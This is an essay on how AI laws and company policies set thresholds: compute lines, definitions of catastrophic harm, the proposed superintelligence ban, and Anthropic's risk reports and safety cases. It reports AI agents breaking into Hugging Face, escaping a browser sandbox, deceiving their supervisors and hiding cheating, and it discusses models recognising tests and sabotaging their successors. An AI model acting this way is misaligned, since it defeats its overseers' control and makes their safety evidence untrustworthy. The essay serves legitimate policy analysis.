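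The better defence of compute thresholds is that companies and regulators can use them to identify which models need proper tests. Few supporters think the thresholds measure danger. If a threshold flags a harmless model, the company has to do some testing and paperwork but can keep its product. This defence works well for models above the threshold. It works less well for the hacking model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, because the Commission would have to find out about that model before it could designate it.

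### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training by the developer. The fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small companies are exempt from most of the law even if they train a very large model.

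New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that passed in June 2025 set a minimum computing cost of $100 million for most covered models and defined critical harm as starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both states now use thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and both define catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

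California's definition also restricts how the harm can happen. It must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

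Murder normally requires a certain state of mind, and people disagree about whether an AI system can have one. California's legislators avoided this question with the words "if a human had done it", which classify an AI system's conduct by what it would legally be if a person had done the same. Courts already infer people's intentions largely from their actions, so the definition is close to a behavioural one. It could still cause problems in unusual cases. If a model shuts off a hospital's power while carrying out an instruction to save electricity, it is hard to say what a human who did that would have intended, since a human would have known about the patients.

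These definitions of harm are much broader than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which starts at thousands of deaths. A risk of 200 deaths from a weapon that a model helped design counts as catastrophic under California law but is too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

SB 53 leaves companies to specify which abilities are dangerous, since neither the 10²⁶ line nor the definition of catastrophic risk does so. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation of the developer's own framework. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

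Phrases in company policies, such as "functionally substitute" and "many hardened real-world critical systems", now have legal consequences in California, even though no legislator wrote them. A company can reduce its legal exposure by choosing looser wording, but it has to do so in public. Arguments over the thresholds in these policies therefore also concern what state law requires.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

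In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a criminal law that depends on a disputed concept, artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines the term in two ways. A system qualifies if it has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

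News reports described the definition more narrowly. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or that could plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), superintelligence usually means AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. The sponsors' summary includes systems that "match or exceed" people, so its wording would ban AGI as well. Anyone who accepts the argument in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence could say that companies already make the banned systems.

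"Exceed" also doesn't specify which humans a system has to beat, or at how many things. A model might beat the median adult at 95 of 100 kinds of mental task, the best expert at 60, and still fall behind a child at one. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a guide to a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced a year earlier, describes another version. Hawley's evaluation programme would have to examine systems that work for long periods without people, match or outdo humans at most kinds of thinking, and might alter themselves to escape human control. But the bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they fit that description.

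Comparison with human cognition also doesn't fit the sponsors' purpose very well. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Sanders, describes the aim as stopping anyone from "building machines humans cannot control". A system could be better than people at every mental task and still do what they tell it to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer had escaped OpenAI's control, though nobody thought they were superintelligent.

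The second half of the definition, about disempowering humanity, is closer to the purpose but nearly impossible to test. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban can't define AI by the catastrophe it might cause, because regulation has to apply before the harm occurs. The essay recommends that legislators ban clearly defined earlier steps, as nuclear treaties do, and hold companies liable for reaching them, regardless of intent. Otherwise, it warns, companies will follow the wording of a vague rule while defeating its purpose.

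### The precursor traits

Sanders and Casar's bill does cover earlier steps toward superintelligence. It prohibits people from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The list includes the five traits below, most of which leading models of 2026 already meet on a plain reading.

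| Trait | What models of 2026 can do | Would they meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or "greatly" accelerating AI research and development | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration | Probably |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Astra broke out of a widely used browser's sandbox | Yes |
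| Providing "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | OpenAI treats Astra as High for biology, as a precaution | Probably, if a little help is enough |
| Deceiving humans | In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating | Yes |
| Modifying its own functions | Coding agents can rewrite the software that runs them | Depends on whether that software counts |

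The evidence of deception is unusually good. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. But much simpler systems also have this trait. A poker program deceives humans every time it bluffs, and a court could exclude it only by deciding that bluffing at poker couldn't lead to superintelligence. The history of chess suggests that people have both overestimated and underestimated where such abilities lead.

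Deception and "uplift" are poor precursors compared with uranium enrichment, which nuclear inspectors can measure. If one inspector reports that a sample is 20% uranium-235, another can check it. Deception has no unit of measurement, and "uplift" leaves open who gets the help and what the help is compared with, as company policies do.

### The critics and the sponsors

One of several objections from Reason, a libertarian magazine, is that the bill seems to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weak because governments restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens on the same grounds, and a rule meant to prevent catastrophes would be of little use if it applied only after one had happened.

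The objection about current models is much stronger. In their press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, both of which are traits listed in the bill. As Reason points out, people could debate whether a doubled pace of improvement counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier to dispute. By the sponsors' own description, their bill would outlaw the models that leading companies develop now. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

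In September, before Reason's article appeared, Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He rejected voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

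These are reasons to regulate, and several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. But the reasons don't answer the complaint about the definition unless the sponsors mean to ban current models. The sponsors may intend that, since they listed what those models can do as grounds for the bill. However, the bill would also temporarily pause advanced AI and then require a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve models before deployment. If nearly every advanced model has a precursor trait, the permanent ban would leave the department with very little to approve.

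The sponsors' summary suggests a possible solution to this problem, since the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. A company might remove a model's hacking ability and then apply for approval. However, training a model to refuse requests hides an ability without removing it, and nobody yet knows how to reliably remove the ability to deceive people from a model that is good at conversation. The bill's practical effect would therefore depend more on how strictly officials and courts read the list of traits than on the bill's definition of superintelligence.

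In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it might get Republican support. The original bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it, so the new bill would need its own definition. Anthropic's experience suggests that writing one would be difficult, since the company has reworded its own threshold five times and METR still couldn't measure the acceleration precisely. An imprecise threshold is tolerable in a policy under which the company starts keeping better records, but it would be much harder to defend in a law that sends people to prison, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

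Legislators in Britain have proposed a ban too. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to the fear that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. Legislators who share that fear may still define the banned systems differently. If one country banned systems that match people and the other banned only those that exceed them, a company could legally continue a project banned in the first country by moving it to the second. The American bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and those agreements would need a single definition that inspectors from both countries could apply to the same model.

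(Some bills rely on an even more difficult word. Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* explains a House bill as a response to the lack of research on how to stop AI from becoming "self-aware".)

### When the White House renamed AI

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump issued an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes. This gave "superintelligence" a second official meaning. Trump had said the week before that "artificial" makes AI "sound fake".

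The order doesn't change any law. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the definition of AI already in the United States Code, and that existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A program that recommends films is therefore a super intelligence in the federal government's language, though not in the term's usual technical sense.

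A statute that defines its own terms should avoid this confusion. If Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, judges would apply the Act's definition, so film recommendation systems would remain legal. A statute or contract that used "superintelligence" without defining it would be more vulnerable, because judges would look for the word's ordinary meaning. American courts generally use the meaning a word had when the legislature passed the law, so the order shouldn't affect older laws. Courts might read the word more broadly in a law passed in 2030, after federal agencies had spent several years calling every chatbot SI on their websites.

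Dickey sees a more immediate problem for organisations, which now have to manage two sets of terms that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not all. For example, a company with a spam filter might wrongly answer "no" when a federal form asks if it uses super intelligence, because the term covers the filter.

The confusion could also spread into statutes. The order gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to laws that mention AI. If Congress adopted the broad meaning and later banned superintelligence in the narrow sense, federal law would use nearly identical terms for all AI and for the kind it criminalizes. Careful drafting could keep the two meanings separate, but using different words would be safer.

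### Three bills on frontier models

Members of Congress have also made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but their definitions would have to serve different purposes.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. To know that it has to apply, a company must be able to tell before release whether its model counts as advanced. A compute threshold would work fairly well for this, since an unnecessary application is only a nuisance.

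Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The power to block a dangerous model makes the definition of a covered system less important, because officials can test the model itself. The dispute is then over what counts as "dangerous" and whether officials find out about the model in time.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the most demanding. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would require measuring that growth. When METR tried to do this at Anthropic, the result depended heavily on which benchmarks it chose. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold a year, Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to 2024, developers could by then reach the same ability with about a fifth of the computation (1 ÷ 2.8^1.5), and any fixed compute threshold in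 the final text would already be out of date.

### Should a statute set the line, or an agency?

Letting an agency update a legal threshold may not be enough to keep a rule effective. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of powerful computers. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that the first threshold for a "high-performance computer" was 195 million theoretical operations a second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries. A legislature would probably have been slower, but even faster updates couldn't have fixed the underlying problem, which was that the controls depended on computing power being scarce when it was becoming cheap everywhere.

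*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where what a law regulates turns out to be a poor proxy for the law's purpose. The risk is greatest early in a technology's life, because legislators then know least about its effects. Waiting also has drawbacks, so they have to choose some terms before they understand those effects well.

An agency also needs to know what its threshold is supposed to track. Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁵ operations and Anthropic's estimated trends continue for three years, with training compute growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year. To cover only the largest models, the agency should raise the threshold to 10²⁵ × 4.2³, or about 7.4 × 10²⁶. To cover every model with the abilities that 10²⁵ operations used to produce, it should lower the threshold to 10²⁵ ÷ 2.8³, or about 4.6 × 10²³.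 The two results differ by a factor of about 1,600. A legislature should choose between them, because the choice depends on how much risk and how much regulation people want, which technical expertise can't determine.

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure itself to reflect better algorithms or hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions each year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The European method is faster, but California's gives companies more certainty and makes it harder for a new administration to quietly change the definitions.

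In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to a federal agency's interpretation of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. If Congress wrote only "advanced AI" and left the phrase undefined, a company could ask a court to read it differently from the regulator. Congress can avoid much of this problem by explicitly giving the agency the power to define the term and stating the purpose the definition must serve.

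In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of computing. They say the boundary moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions a system has. This definition handles the run-time hacker much better than the 10²⁵ threshold does. But a company can't tell from the definition whether it has to notify anyone, so it works as a description of the field but would need an agency with good testers before it could work as law.

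Few governments have such an agency. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Governments that build up testing may keep it secret. AGORA's machine-generated summary of a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, lists "classified benchmarking for AI models" among the order's measures. Secret tests are harder for developers to train on and may protect information about weapons, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether officials have moved a threshold, or why.

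The case for writing a threshold into the statute is strongest when the penalty is prison, because people should be able to read what the crime is. Legislatures have less reason to specify which tests to use, since these may need to change with every generation of models. Compute thresholds that trigger paperwork and testing fall in between, and a number in the statute that an agency can revise seems a reasonable compromise. If a legislature leaves an ability threshold to an agency that has no testers of its own, the agency will have to rely on the companies' results, and often on their definitions too.

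## Thresholds based on access, use and estimated risk

Access-based thresholds depend on what a system can reach, such as accounts, machines, money or code. An agency may be able to find this out even if it can't test what the system can do. A hospital, for example, can list the programs that can change the settings on its drug pumps. Connecting a chatbot to the pumps puts patients in more danger, even though the chatbot is no more intelligent than before. Use-based thresholds depend on how much people rely on a system.

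### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives this view a formal model. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, separates three things that arguments about superintelligence often run together:

- Knowledge is what a system can read from the start, without running experiments or breaking into anything.
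- Control is the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access.
- Intelligence is how well it chooses hypotheses. Two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget each submit a ranked list of proposals. The more intelligent system is the one whose proposals more often pass an agreed experiment, with extra credit for those near the top.

Archimedes had plenty of intelligence in this sense, but he couldn't have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebra and centuries of later measurements.

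Luuk then writes a system's competence, meaning its power to affect the world, as IKC + KC + C, where intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control, or access, (C) are each scored from 0 to 1. The first term represents new discoveries, and the second represents following known procedures. The third represents what access alone makes possible, as when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits a police state. For example, a system with full intelligence (I = 1), half the knowledge it needs (K = 0.5) and little access (C = 0.1) has a competence of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. That would fall to 0.15 if the system had no intelligence and to 0 if it had no control.

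However, C appears in every term, so the formula couldn't have given any other result. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, and it is better read as a statement of the view than as evidence for it.

Luuk also ran a simulation in which an agent looks for useful discoveries among 100 real hypotheses and, in the harder versions, 900 duds. Some hypotheses become testable only after others succeed. The agent's intelligence, β (beta), is the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of one at random. Each test takes 1 unit of time in the digital versions and 100 in the physical ones. In some versions, ten key tests also need authorisation, which makes them 20 times slower if digital and 5 times slower if physical.

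| Version | Average time, "regular" agent (β = 0.1) | Average time, "superintelligent" agent (β = 0.9) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

Luuk's main result is that the speed-up can't exceed the ratio of the two agents' levels of intelligence, here 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If a share *r* of the hypotheses would succeed, an agent with intelligence β has a β + (1 − β)*r* chance of picking a good one. When *r* is 5%, that chance is 0.905 for the superintelligent agent and 0.145 for the regular one, a ratio of about 6. The ratio approaches 9 as good hypotheses become rarer. In the easiest version, where good hypotheses were common, the speed-up was only 1.8.

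Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligence to take over within days by inventing new physical technology. Intelligence saves a lot of time only when good ideas are hard to find, and even then someone has to wait for each experiment. Luuk concludes that governments should focus on restricting what AI systems can do and what they can read.

The cap on the speed-up follows from the simulation's assumptions. A system that always chooses well can be at most ten times as fast as one that chooses well a tenth of the time, but nobody has measured how often real scientists or real AI systems choose well. When Luuk lowered the weaker agent's β to 0.009, the cap rose to 100 and the observed speed-up reached 55. The simulation also fixes how long a test takes, although Luuk concedes that a clever system might invent an instrument that makes all later tests much faster.

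The finding about authorisation is also weaker than it looks. Luuk argues that such safeguards hold back the cleverest systems most, because authorisation slowed the superintelligent agent 4.9-fold and the regular one only 1.6-fold. But the regular agent lost more time (56 units against 41), and the superintelligent agent finished sooner with the safeguards than the regular agent did without them.

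More importantly for thresholds, the simulated agents always wait for authorisation. Real agents have bypassed it. GPT-6 Astra got out of a browser's sandbox, and other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Luuk counts a break-in as an increase in control, so a system's level of control depends partly on how well it can hack. A threshold that counted only the permissions people meant to grant would trigger too late for a system that hacks well. Luuk replies that a reachable flaw is a property of a particular system, not something a superintelligence is bound to find, and recommends physical keys and approval by several people. That seems right, but somebody has to test these safeguards against a capable model to know whether they work.

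### When harm depends on adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) look at the organisations around a system. They expect AI to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They go on to ask how to speed up the trials safely, whereas people who want to protect the status quo tend to stop at pointing out the delay. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying on aligned models or on keeping models out of the wrong hands.

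Their essay announces a new research organisation and doesn't propose any thresholds, but it helps show where use-based thresholds would work. If banks gradually let AI decide who gets a loan, a regulator can track the share of loan decisions AI makes and require audits when it reaches, say, 20%. An ability threshold might trigger years before any bank had adopted the system. An attacker with a downloaded model doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, so use-based thresholds help much less in that case. Kapoor and colleagues still measure ability, using long, messy research tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

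### Anthropic's threshold for systems it relies on

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings already depends partly on use. Its definition combines four kinds of condition.

| Wording in the policy | Kind of condition | What an assessor has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "highly relied on" | Use | How much work depends on the system, and who checks it |
| "extensive access to sensitive assets" | Access | Which code, data and accounts it can reach |
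| "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | Ability | How well it can work alone and hide what it does |
| Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Estimated risk | Whether the first three add up to a serious danger |

Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where models could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. A model can meet the threshold without wanting anything, since the policy covers sabotage committed "deliberately or inadvertently". In a report on sabotage risk, Anthropic likewise included innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes situations. The threshold still depends on ability. A company may rely heavily on a spreadsheet program that has access to its accounts, but the program has no capacity for subterfuge.

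Whether an AI is "highly relied on" is probably easier to measure than whether it is intelligent, but an assessor would need to know how much of its work goes unchecked. Suppose AI writes 90% of one company's code and engineers read every line, while at another company AI writes 40% and nobody reads it. The second company is more exposed to sabotage, even though it uses AI less.

A company can get back below a threshold of this kind in an afternoon by withdrawing a model's access, whereas removing an ability from a trained model may be impossible. An old model can also cross the threshold when somebody gives it new passwords, with no training run or release to prompt a fresh assessment. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, every three to six months, and permissions can change many times in between. A log of permissions that alerted the safety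 team to large changes would suit this threshold better than assessments on a fixed schedule.

### Probability times severity

Access, use and ability all matter because they affect risk, so a company could try to set its limit on risk directly. Risk in this sense is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people and a 1 in 100 chance each year of one that kills 10 both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year. A company that cares more about the larger disaster needs a separate limit for each size of harm.

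Such a limit can help a company set its ability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) advise. Some invented numbers show how:

1. A company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model causes an additional attack of the larger kind.
2. Fifty groups a year attempt one, and without the model each has a one in a million chance of success.
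3. The model may therefore add at most 0.0001 ÷ 50, or two in a million, to each group's chance. In other words, it may triple it.
4. The hardest step is growing the pathogen, which 1% of novices manage. If the model helps only with that step, it needs safeguards once it would raise the 1% above 3%.

Testers can look for that rise in a harmless substitute task, so the limit on risk becomes a limit on ability. However, the result depends heavily on the number of groups, which nobody knows. With 500 groups the limit would fall from 3% to 1.2%, and with 10 it would rise to 11%. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if three of the numbers could each be three times too high or too low, the estimated risk could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. Even the testable step needs a large trial, with more than 700 novices in each arm of the trial to distinguish 1% from 3% reliably.

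An ability threshold depends on the same guesses, but they are usually unstated. Anyone who chooses 3% has in effect assumed something about the number of attackers. Estimating the risk makes a company write its assumptions down, where others can object to them. Once the threshold is set, it makes sense to rely on the trial result, because a company in a hurry could otherwise lower its estimate from 50 groups to 10 and nobody could prove it wrong.

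Sabotage by a model poses a similar problem. If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests, its true rate of sabotage could still be as high as about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean results from tests that the model couldn't distinguish from real work.

Anthropic mostly describes its conclusions about risk in words. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" that month. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimate doubled or grew a hundredfold.

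### From lists of safeguards to arguments

A company can make a safety case for accepting a risk that nobody can calculate precisely. The case sets out a main claim, the smaller claims it depends on, and the evidence for each. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out such a case for the models Anthropic had released by that summer. They judged the risk from misaligned autonomous actions to be very low but not fully negligible, and published reviews by two colleagues and by METR alongside their report.

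In February 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its whole policy around such arguments. Earlier versions had matched levels of ability with AI Safety Levels, which were lists of required safeguards, and Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. It dropped that promise and now considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It instead recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" at each threshold that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. The change began in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold.

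Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is an example of these arguments. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that does exist, and that the company has considered the right threats. Some claims depend on others. If the models were good at hiding misbehaviour, the lack of observed severe cases would be much less reassuring. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation of its argument.

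An argument can also fail because of a factual mistake that involves no disputed concept. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in August and revised its February risk assessment for the worse. The disclosure was partly due to the redesigned policy, which requires each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the last one. But Anthropic had published the February assessment without knowing that the classifiers were partly switched off.

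### Who decides that an argument is strong?

Williams and Freund assessed the redesign in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's blog that gives their own views, not the organisation's. They disliked the redesign at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive. The old policy had always contained an escape clause, and they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company wouldn't keep. They also welcomed the Risk Reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

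One of Anthropic's reasons for the change is that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's November determination on automated research fits this reasoning, because meeting that threshold no longer committed the company to the most demanding security. Companies may well be more honest about thresholds that require little of them, but those thresholds also protect people less.

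Williams and Freund's main criticism of the new system is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's". It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge whether each leading developer's arguments are adequate.

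Outside review has improved since then, though unevenly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. For the study of research speed that METR published two weeks later, Anthropic gave the reviewers much more information and let them disclose whether it had redacted anything important. Even then, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Reviewers who see everything may therefore still disagree about whether an argument is strong. (Anthropic's August report also includes a review of the misalignment argument by Claude, which is an odd choice of referee on whether Claude can be trusted.)

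Flexible standards are hard to enforce. If a developer's framework promises that classifiers will screen every conversation, an official can use the logs to show that the classifiers were off. But if the framework promises only a strong argument, the developer can nearly always produce some argument, and the official has to persuade a court that it was weak. This difficulty matters in California, where the state can penalise a developer for violating its own framework.

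A fixed list of protections has the opposite defect, because a developer could keep every listed classifier running while attackers used a method nobody had anticipated. Anthropic partly combines the two approaches. It promises to maintain or improve named protections against biological and chemical misuse, and relies more on arguments in other areas. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

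### Reliance, control and adequacy

Thresholds based on access and use replace some disputed terms with others, some of which are harder to define than others. "Reliance" is fairly manageable, because a regulator can define it as the share of code that reaches important systems without a person reading it, or as how long an organisation could operate if the AI system were switched off. The regulator may choose a poor measure, but people can see what they are arguing about.

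"Control" is more confusing because people use it in two senses. Luuk thinks officials should restrict the control an AI system has. Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth and situational awareness concerns the control people have over the system and might lose. A law that called for "limits on control" without saying whose could mean nearly opposite things to two careful readers. "Permissions" would be clearer for what people have granted a system, but the law would also need a term for what the system could take without permission.

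"Adequate" and "strong" are the hardest terms to define. Two reviewers might agree on all the evidence and both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, but only one accepts the argument because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. More testing won't settle that disagreement, but a stated limit on risk would, even if the estimates remained rough.

Disputes about the mind can also arise over the premises of a risk assessment. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems doesn't mention awareness, but its argument that the risk is low depends on its models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. Anthropic lists as another limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. People who agree that the threshold applies can therefore still disagree about whether the models are safe to use, because they disagree about how much situational awareness the models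 have.
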